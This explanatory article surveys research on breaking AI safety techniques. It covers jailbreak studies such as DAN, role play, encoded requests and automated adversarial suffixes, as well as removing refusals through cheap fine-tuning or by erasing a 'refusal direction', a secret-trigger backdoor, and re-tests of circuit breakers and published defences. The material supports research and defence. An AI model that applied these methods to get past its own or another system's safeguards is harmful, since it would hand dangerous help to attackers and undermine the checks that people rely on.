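# Who finds the flaws in AI safety techniques, and why

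## What counts as a flaw, and who can find one

An AI safety technique is a method meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, or to detect when it does. The best-known ones are for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The harms range from helping someone make a chemical weapon to sending a user's private email to a stranger. Companies and academics publish these techniques with test results, and other people often show later that the results overstated how well the techniques worked. A technique's builders are the people who design it and publish the claim that it works. The finder is the person, group or program that first shows publicly that the claim fails.

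### Six techniques

In refusal training, developers train a model on examples and ratings until it declines harmful requests by itself. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) called this the primary safeguard against malicious use, but added that attackers can bypass it with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help it is meant to refuse.

Circuit breakers act on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that the activations behind a harmful answer shift in an unrelated direction, and the model produces nonsense or a refusal instead.

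Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define the goal of unlearning as removing or suppressing specific knowledge while leaving the rest of a model's abilities alone. Removal and suppression are different aims, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts unlearning methods by which of the two their builders intend.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its text, images or sound so that a detector can identify them as machine-made. It has to survive editing and be rare enough in human work that the detector does not wrongly flag it.

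A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is doing something specific, such as lying or giving a harmful answer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

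Classifier safeguards are separate AI models that score the user's inputs and the main model's outputs, and stop the exchange when a score passes a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trained theirs on synthetic examples they generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

### The gap between claim and result

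A flaw is a gap between a published claim and a later result, so it depends on what the builders claimed as much as on what they built. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector of unsafe inputs and reports that an attacker who knows the model's internals can evade it. The builders claim only that it catches new unsafe inputs from people who have not adapted to it. A tester would therefore find a flaw by showing that the detector misses next year's ordinary unsafe inputs, but not by designing an input to evade it, since the paper already reports that weakness.

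Some techniques work until somebody tries hard to defeat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and got through most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most. Other techniques fail on ordinary new data even when nobody is attacking them, as when a detector trained on one model's writing misclassifies another's.

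Sometimes a test does not measure what its builders claimed, and finding this flaw can take no more than reading the test set. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues read 160 requests that an earlier study had used as examples of policy violations. One of them was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?" Of the ten requests under political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. Whether a model answers or refuses questions the policy allows does not show whether it is safe.

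### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the technique fails to prevent the forbidden result. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many studies count each harmful request as one attempt, even if it is tried several times, and record a success if any try works. The meaning of the rate therefore depends on the number of tries.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can hang on this. Builders test a defence on a fixed list of 100 old jailbreaks, one for each of 100 harmful requests, and send each once. Two get through, so the rate is 2%. This is a static test. A second tester learns how the defence works and rewrites the prompts accordingly, which makes it an adaptive test. Suppose the rewriting raises the chance of success on a single try from 2% to 15%, and the tester makes ten tries at each request. If each try has chance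 p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

which for p = 0.15 and K = 10 comes to 0.80. The same defence now scores 80%. Rewriting without retrying would have given 15%, and retrying the old prompts ten times would have given 18%. Even that 18% assumes that every old prompt has the same small chance. If two of the prompts always work and the other 98 never do, ten tries still give 2%.

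The measured gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies widely. Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked guard against prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in material that an AI assistant will process, such as a web page. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a guard that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero but failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks raised the average success rate across defences from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model, and by only 11.5 percentage points on another.

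Effort probably explains much of the spread. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and ran a contest with more than 500 people. The study with the smaller gaps kept to 40 test cases per model because running every adaptive attack on all of them cost too much. An adaptive result is best read as a lower bound, because a more patient tester might do better.

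### What else moves the figure

Even apart from the difference between static and adaptive testing, measured attack success rates are noisy. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined the whole evaluation procedure, from choosing prompts to scoring answers, and found problems at each stage. Test sets commonly hold 100 to 500 prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a rival defence with a 45% rate on a test of that size may be no better. Inconsistent methods and the judges that score the answers add to the noise. Beyer and colleagues argue that, together, these problems can sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

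The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. It is usually another language model, since people are slow and expensive. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers had people label 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and the labellers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases. Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. That result may understate their overall accuracy, because the sample left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, including plain refusals that any judge should get right. The doubt about attack success rates is harder to dismiss, because a study would have counted every answer in the sample as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which makes up to 10,000 tries per request, had the lowest rate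 once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Judges also miss harmful answers, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

These errors do not cancel out when two systems face the same judge. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show, the rate a study should expect to report is

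(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. But the reported rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second system those figures are 90% and 30%.

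The number of tries can affect an attack's score more than anything else. The same researchers re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 tries at each request, and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. The researchers also gave Llama 2 7B the 160 dubious requests described above, without disguising them, and sampled 50 answers to each with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% on a single try, but it used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

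The right count depends on whom the technique has to stop. A curious user tries once or twice, while a determined attacker keeps going, at the risk of being banned if the service is monitored. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers eventually needed so many flagged attempts to build an attack that an ordinary account would probably have been banned. Nobody monitors retries on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

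### Access

The flaws a tester can find also depend on the tester's access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines four kinds. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and study outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its activations, its gradients (which show how a small change in the input would alter the output) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and internal test results. Researchers draw the borders differently. Nasr and colleagues count a model's output probabilities as black-box information, while Casper and colleagues count them as grey-box.

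Black-box access is enough to run test sets, handwritten attacks and attacks developed on another model, but not to study an input filter apart from the model behind it. It severely limits tests of unlearning, because a tester can show that the forbidden knowledge remains by eliciting it, but failing to elicit it does not show that it is gone. Training the model further is a much stronger test because it can restore dormant abilities.

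A student with a rented computer can have white-box access to an open-weight model. For a closed model, the company decides what access outsiders get, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes that access as often black-box only. Outside testers also have little time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

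People disagree about whether a flaw found with privileged access should count. Nasr and colleagues follow the old rule of computer security that a tester should assume an attacker who knows the design, because the question is whether the defence works, not how well its builders keep a secret. OpenAI stresses that some failures AISI found would have been much harder to reach for attackers without that access. Whether such a flaw counts depends mostly on how the safety claim is worded. Any attack disproves a claim that no attack exists, however privileged the finder. But if the claim is that attacks take too many resources, only evidence about those resources can disprove it, so every success rate should be reported with the access, hours and money used.

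### The finders

Insiders work for the company that built or deployed the technique. They have the most access and the most to lose, but they do publish flaws. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, reported two classes of attack that defeated the company's earlier classifiers. Academics work at universities and often choose open-weight models, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model without notice. Independent researchers work outside companies, universities and governments, and the unpaid ones are hobbyists.

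Contracted testers attack by invitation. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a firm that runs bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests.

Some government institutes that test AI models get access that few other outsiders have. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal monitors. It received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. AISI says its evaluations benefited from such access at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attack that combined these holes with a hijacking of the agent worked about half the time.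 OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself, so it is hard to separate the state institute's work from the automated agent's. Rival and partner companies are just as hard to separate from other flaw-finders. *The Attacker Moves Second* has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with academics, staff of two smaller firms and a participant in MATS, a fellowship that pairs newer researchers with established mentors. The survey by Barez and colleagues includes an author affiliated with both the University of Oxford and AISI. Several developers of circuit breakers worked for or advised a start-up, Gray Swan AI, while holding posts at Carnegie Mellon University.

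Researchers also move between attack and defence, and between employers. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson published a well-known automated jailbreak with Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who were then at Google DeepMind. A year later Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson helped build a defence called circuit breakers. By 2025 Nasr had moved to OpenAI and Carlini to Anthropic, and circuit breakers were one of the 12 defences they tried to break.

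## Refusal training: users first, then academics

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. At that stage it will continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. To change this, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better, with guidelines that favour a refusal when the request is harmful. From many such choices they train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other:

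chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe what OpenAI added to this goal for InstructGPT, the model on which it based GPT-4. In simplified form, training maximises

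average score − β × (distance from the original model) + γ × (accuracy at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ set the weight of the two additions. The additions keep the model fluent, but they also mean that the training never optimises for safety alone.

Developers' claims for this method were mostly comparative. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in 2022 papers that the training carried over from one language to another. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and a month later Anthropic called Claude v1.3 "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". The models did well on undisguised requests. Of the 32 harmful ones that Wei and colleagues sent, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none.

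Company staff published failures in their own models before the public found any. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic researchers released transcripts of people trying to get harmful answers from the company's models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described an attack through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Wei and colleagues tried a version of it, and it worked on 53% of the same 32 requests. But few people outside the field read such reports, whereas ChatGPT let anyone look for failures themselves.

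### The users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users began posting jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit almost at once. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now", in which users told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how such prompts spread. They worked at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, and the company NetApp. The earliest DAN prompt in their data appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release.

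Researchers gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared by December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts posted jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account refined and shared 36 over 250 days.

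The researchers also report 131 jailbreak "communities", which are groups of prompts that an algorithm sorted by similar wording, not groups of people. About nine in ten held fewer than nine prompts and circulated for an average of 42 days. The larger ones spread through 24 accounts over 208 days.

How long people share a prompt is a poor guide to how long it works, so Shen and colleagues also tried 55 prompts from the largest groups on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on June's and 10% on November's. These averages overstate the jailbreaks' effect, because the March version answered 41% of the test questions without one. Many of the questions were about topics the model rarely refused to discuss, such as political lobbying. On questions about illegal activity, which are a better test, the March version answered 5% of plain requests,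 52% with a typical jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

The best-known prompts therefore worked for months before OpenAI stopped most of them, and the fix was shallow. When the researchers attached an old jailbreak to a harmless question, such as the sum of 1 and 1, the November version of the model refused that too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak itself. Small wording changes raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

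The people who created the early jailbreaks were easy to find because they posted in public. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). The researchers approached the most active posters first and asked each for more names. The interviewees' jobs included machine learning engineer, penetration tester, artist, game designer and "inventory at a weed farm". Eight had doctorates, and two gave high school as their highest education. Some attacked models for a living, but most did it in their own time.

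Most of them did it out of curiosity and for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many were also worried about what the technology might do, and one wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have it under control. Others enjoyed the attention online or hoped to be hired to do the same work. Outside the professional teams, an attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Most interviewees had no system for recording what they tried, and several thought they should have one.

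All this comes from people who chose to share their jailbreaks openly and then talk about them, so unsurprisingly none admitted to bad intentions. One of the three authors was also an interviewee. In the Discord data, by contrast, members who shared one family of prompts asked others to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection, and it took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Companies benefited from the open sharing before they began to pay bounties for jailbreaks. Inie and colleagues found that professional testers built their own collections of techniques from Twitter, and that model developers also used the public repositories. Writing jailbreaks did not require much training. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study in which 92 people of varied expertise wrote them. People with no computing background could do it, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher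 tended to succeed more often.

### Why refusals fail

The users had shown that refusals failed but had not explained why. In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two causes and tested them with black-box access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3.

Wei and colleagues called the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can set the first two goals against the third by writing a prompt with harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. Once the model has begun a cooperative answer, its original training makes it more likely to continue than to switch to a refusal. Wei and colleagues checked this by reversing one set of instructions and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell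 from 25% to zero.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a huge and varied set of texts, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand some requests that look like nothing in its safety training. Wei and colleagues used requests in a text encoding that people do not normally write in. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, so the attack did not work. GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Because the more capable model was easier to attack in this way, the researchers concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

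Their strongest combination of techniques for GPT-4 worked on 94% of the 32 requests, and their strongest for Claude worked on 84%. When they tried 28 attacks on each request, at least one worked every time for both models. On 317 requests the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the three best attacks together succeeded on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

An amateur's prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the 32 requests, and only the academics' strongest combination beat it. It never worked on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless question inside the same role play, much as GPT-3.5 later refused to add 1 and 1.

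Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because the companies keep their training data and methods private. The explanation has still lasted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the second cause by testing whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed when combined. The Berkeley team told OpenAI and Anthropic about its results before publishing. Its money came from the US National Science Foundation, the Simons Foundation and several company-funded awards, including one from Google and one from Meta.

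Insiders later found a flaw that fits the pattern. In April 2024 Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a study by its own researchers and outside academics. It showed that a very long prompt filled with invented examples of a compliant assistant could get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and that the effect grew with the number of examples. The attack became practical only because developers, including Anthropic, had greatly increased the amount of text a model could take in at once, which was a selling point.

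### From open models to closed ones

Wei and colleagues wrote most of their attacks by hand. Also in July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the process. This was the jailbreak that preceded Andy Zou's work on circuit breakers. Zou, Nicholas Carlini and the rest of the team came from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit), Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI.

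The researchers had white-box access to the small open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco. A program used the models' gradients to search for strings of text that made a cooperative answer more likely. The researchers then tried the same strings on closed models, with 388 harmful requests. The strings worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Without the strings, GPT-3.5 had complied with 1.8% of requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

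For the higher figures, a request counted as a success if any of four strings worked. The best single string succeeded 34.5% of the time on GPT-4. Even so, the result undercut the idea that keeping a model's weights secret protects it, since an attacker could develop the strings on a different model. Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings worked better against OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which would make Vicuna more similar to GPT-3.5 than to Claude.

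One of the researchers reworded by hand the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked.

### Removing refusals from the model itself

Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes the model itself, because a customer trains it further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford tested whether refusals would survive fine-tuning. They used Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, whose weights they had, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, where customers upload examples but never see the weights.

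Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% on 330 test requests. For Llama 2, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. OpenAI screened customers' uploads, but as far as the researchers could tell, their data did not trigger the screening. The researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, meant only to make the model obedient, and these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 87.3%.

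Customers could do similar damage by accident. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the test requests, up from 5.5%. The starting rate was 5.5% instead of 1.8% because the model had different standing instructions. In all these experiments, GPT-4 graded the answers on a five-point scale, and the rates include only answers that received the worst grade.

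Qi and colleagues acknowledge that developers had not designed refusal training to survive further training. Their result does not contradict what OpenAI claimed for GPT-3.5 as a chatbot, but it shows that the company was selling a service that customers could use to remove the chatbot's main safeguard for very little money. Mixing 100 examples of refusals into a customer's 100 harmful examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still too high. Testing the model after fine-tuning has limits too, because an attacker can hide the change. One altered model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests, but to 63.3% of requests that included a secret trigger.

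The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before they published. More than a year later FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, repeated the experiment on newer ones. Its paper, *Illusory Safety* (2025), reports that fine-tuning still removed refusals from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model.

People with a model's weights need no training examples at all. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Andy Arditi was an independent researcher, and the co-authors included people at ETH Zurich, the University of Maryland, MIT and Anthropic. One can picture a model's activations at any point as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers compared the average position for harmful requests with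 the average for harmless ones:

refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Removing this one component from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing the 100 harmful requests in a standard test set, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Someone with white-box access could therefore switch off most of the refusals that safety training had produced.

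According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues later found whole families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbroken model may still register a request as harmful while answering it. These results complicate the central finding, but it has held up. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), pushing activations along a model's own refusal direction raised the refusal rate in all eight models tested, by 4 to 39 percentage points, and pushing them the other way lowered it by 9 to 28 points. Random pushes of the same size changed it by at most 2 points.

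### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2026

By 2026, developers had had three years to absorb the published explanations. On 11 May that year, FAR.AI reported tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) used DeepSeek's own online service to ask the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. Three kinds of attack then succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain, and the answers were nearly as competent as the model's normal ones. FAR.AI does not give the number of requests behind these rates, but sampling error, a problem in other comparisons, matters little when results are so close to 100%.

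The most effective attack also took the least time, about 15 minutes by Struppek and colleagues' estimate, compared with roughly 45 and 150 minutes for the other two. Somebody had posted it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. An even older prompt, "Do Anything Now", may also still work. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, a group called Neo Research found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was still vulnerable to it, while two other Chinese models, Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6, resisted it.

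DeepSeek could not have fixed every copy of V3.2, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But it could have tested V4-Pro, a new release, against a jailbreak that was already public. Publishing the jailbreak had not led to a fix, though FAR.AI's tests cannot show whether DeepSeek knew of the prompt and ignored it or never looked.

Other developers have responded differently. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says its work led to fixes at OpenAI and Google that made GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro safer. FAR.AI had an interest in showing results, since it was announcing more than $30 million in new funding. But the difference in response is plausible, because FAR.AI worked with OpenAI on the GPT-5 tests, whereas the DeepSeek jailbreak was made public in a social media post.

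Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did respond publicly to concern about misuse. The UK and US state institutes had tested its Kimi K3 model, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. On 24 October 2026 the company introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Sixteen days later FAR.AI published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine. In their tests, the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% when they added the same short text to every request.

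Moonshot's claim was about what K3.1 Pro can do, while FAR.AI measured whether it would refuse. Both can be right if the model agrees to help with a cyberattack and then does it badly. FAR.AI's result is much clearer evidence about refusal training. The attack exploited a weakness that Wei and colleagues had described in 2023, a model's tendency to continue an answer that begins cooperatively.

Some models are now far harder to break. In July 2026 FAR.AI compared four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimated what a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks would cost. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold between models. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack they ran, and they estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. Anthropic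 and OpenAI now use classifiers in addition to refusals.

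## Circuit breakers and the re-testing of published defences

Developers apply refusal training in private and adjust it with each release, so outsiders can only guess what has changed. Academic defences are easier to re-test because they usually come with a paper, a table of results and code. A small group of researchers started re-testing these defences in batches in 2017, when most of the work was on image recognition. Some of them now re-test defences for language models.

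### Three re-tests in image recognition

An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give it the wrong label. By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label these images correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017), both then at the University of California, Berkeley, re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection.

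Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their builders believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Some builders had tested with old, weak attacks, and others only on small grey images of handwritten digits, which turned out to be unusually easy to defend. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attack did not target the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked both the detector and the classifier, every attempt succeeded, and they had to alter the images only about 10% more. On colour photographs, for which its builders had made no claim, the detector could catch 70% of altered images only by wrongly flagging 40% of unaltered ones.

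A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the defences there that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. They defeated six completely and one partly.

All seven defences relied on blocking the gradients that most attacks on a classifier follow. These attacks make one small change after another until the label is wrong. If a defence randomises the image, or passes it through a step that has no usable gradient, the attack has nothing to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, but the builders' attack cannot find them, so the defence looks strong. Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate the missing gradients. They also listed warning signs that builders could check. For example, an attack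 with no limit on how much it may change the image should always succeed, so if it fails, something is wrong with the attack.

The re-test did not contradict any of the claims Aleksander Madry and colleagues had made for their defence, adversarial training, which was one of the nine. In adversarial training, developers generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Madry and colleagues had run all the checks on the list, and their classifier still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly.

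Builders seem to have listened to this criticism. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no papers on new defences included adaptive tests in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team, which now included Madry, re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and bypassed all of them, even though almost all the builders had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

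This time the problem was how the builders had adapted their attacks. Many had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own. Others had optimised the attack for a score that could improve without the attack getting closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the builders had tried. They partly blamed reports of earlier re-tests, which gave the winning attack but not how it was found, so they wrote up their own process from first reading to final result. They also contacted every group of builders before submitting the paper. All but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

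Together the three studies found weaknesses in 30 of 32 defences, though some were much worse than others. The researchers did not pick easy targets. In 2017 they examined the first papers on detection, and in 2018 they examined every relevant defence at one conference. In 2020 they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and reported on every one.

### How circuit breakers work

In June 2024 Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers as a way out of this cycle. An attacker can reach a harmful answer through countless inputs, but it is easier to collect examples of the answers themselves. So the researchers trained the model to break down when it starts to produce such an answer, whatever the input. They described this as removing a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs", instead of fixing its weaknesses one at a time.

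The training needs two collections of text and two copies of the model. One collection contains harmful answers. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for a model that already refuses harmful requests, examples of refusals. One copy of the model stays fixed for comparison while the other learns. At each step the developers run the same text through both copies and compare their activations. Training then minimises

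a × max(0, cos(old activations, new activations)) on harmful text + b × (distance between old and new activations) on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the new activations away from the ones that used to produce harmful answers until the two are at right angles. The second term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text. At the start of training a is much larger than b, and by the end they are equal.

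Zou and colleagues applied the method to two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured how often each complied with harmful requests, both plain and disguised by nine kinds of attack. The average compliance rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3, while scores on tests of general ability dropped by less than 1%. Another model, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with related methods and averaged 0.8%. Zou and colleagues also reported large reductions for a model that takes images and one that operates software tools.

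These tests were more thorough than those many builders run, and some were white-box. The requests and most of the attacks came from HarmBench, a public test suite that three of the builders had helped create. But the builders used a fixed list of old HarmBench attacks to choose their training settings, and they did not design a new attack based on how circuit breakers work.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" lists as a limitation its focus on single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and the model replies. It also calls one of its own tests "unrealistically strong" because the attacker can skip words and feed numbers straight into the model. That attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against Mistral and 9.6% against Llama 3.

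### The re-tests of 2024

Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler, two academics at the Technical University of Munich, thought those two figures were suspiciously low. An attacker who can feed in any numbers can change the input without limit, so the attack should succeed every time, as it should in the check for image classifiers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (July 2024), they made three small changes to the builders' attack. It then succeeded on 100% of requests for both models, an increase of more than 80 percentage points.

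Two of the changes improved the attack's search and raised its success rate to 57.2% for Mistral and 51.7% for Llama 3. The rest of the increase came from sampling 20 answers to each request while the attack ran. The number of tries also explains part of the gap in many other comparisons of attack success rates. Schwinn and Geisler otherwise kept the builders' code and judge, did no further tuning, and checked samples of the answers by hand. The same attack also succeeded every time on three ordinary models without circuit breakers, so the defence made no measurable difference against an attacker with this much access and 20 tries.

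Schwinn and Geisler accepted that such a test overstates the danger to a hosted model, since a customer typing into a company's chatbot can only send words. They considered the attack relevant mostly to open-weight models. Even there, an attacker might find fine-tuning easier. Their result matters mainly as evidence against the builders' claim that training had removed the model's ability to produce harmful answers. If it had, no input should have brought that ability back. The result is much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to misuse a hosted model. The two sides were on good terms. The builders had published their code and models and helped with the re-test, and Schwinn and Geisler thanked them in the Munich paper.

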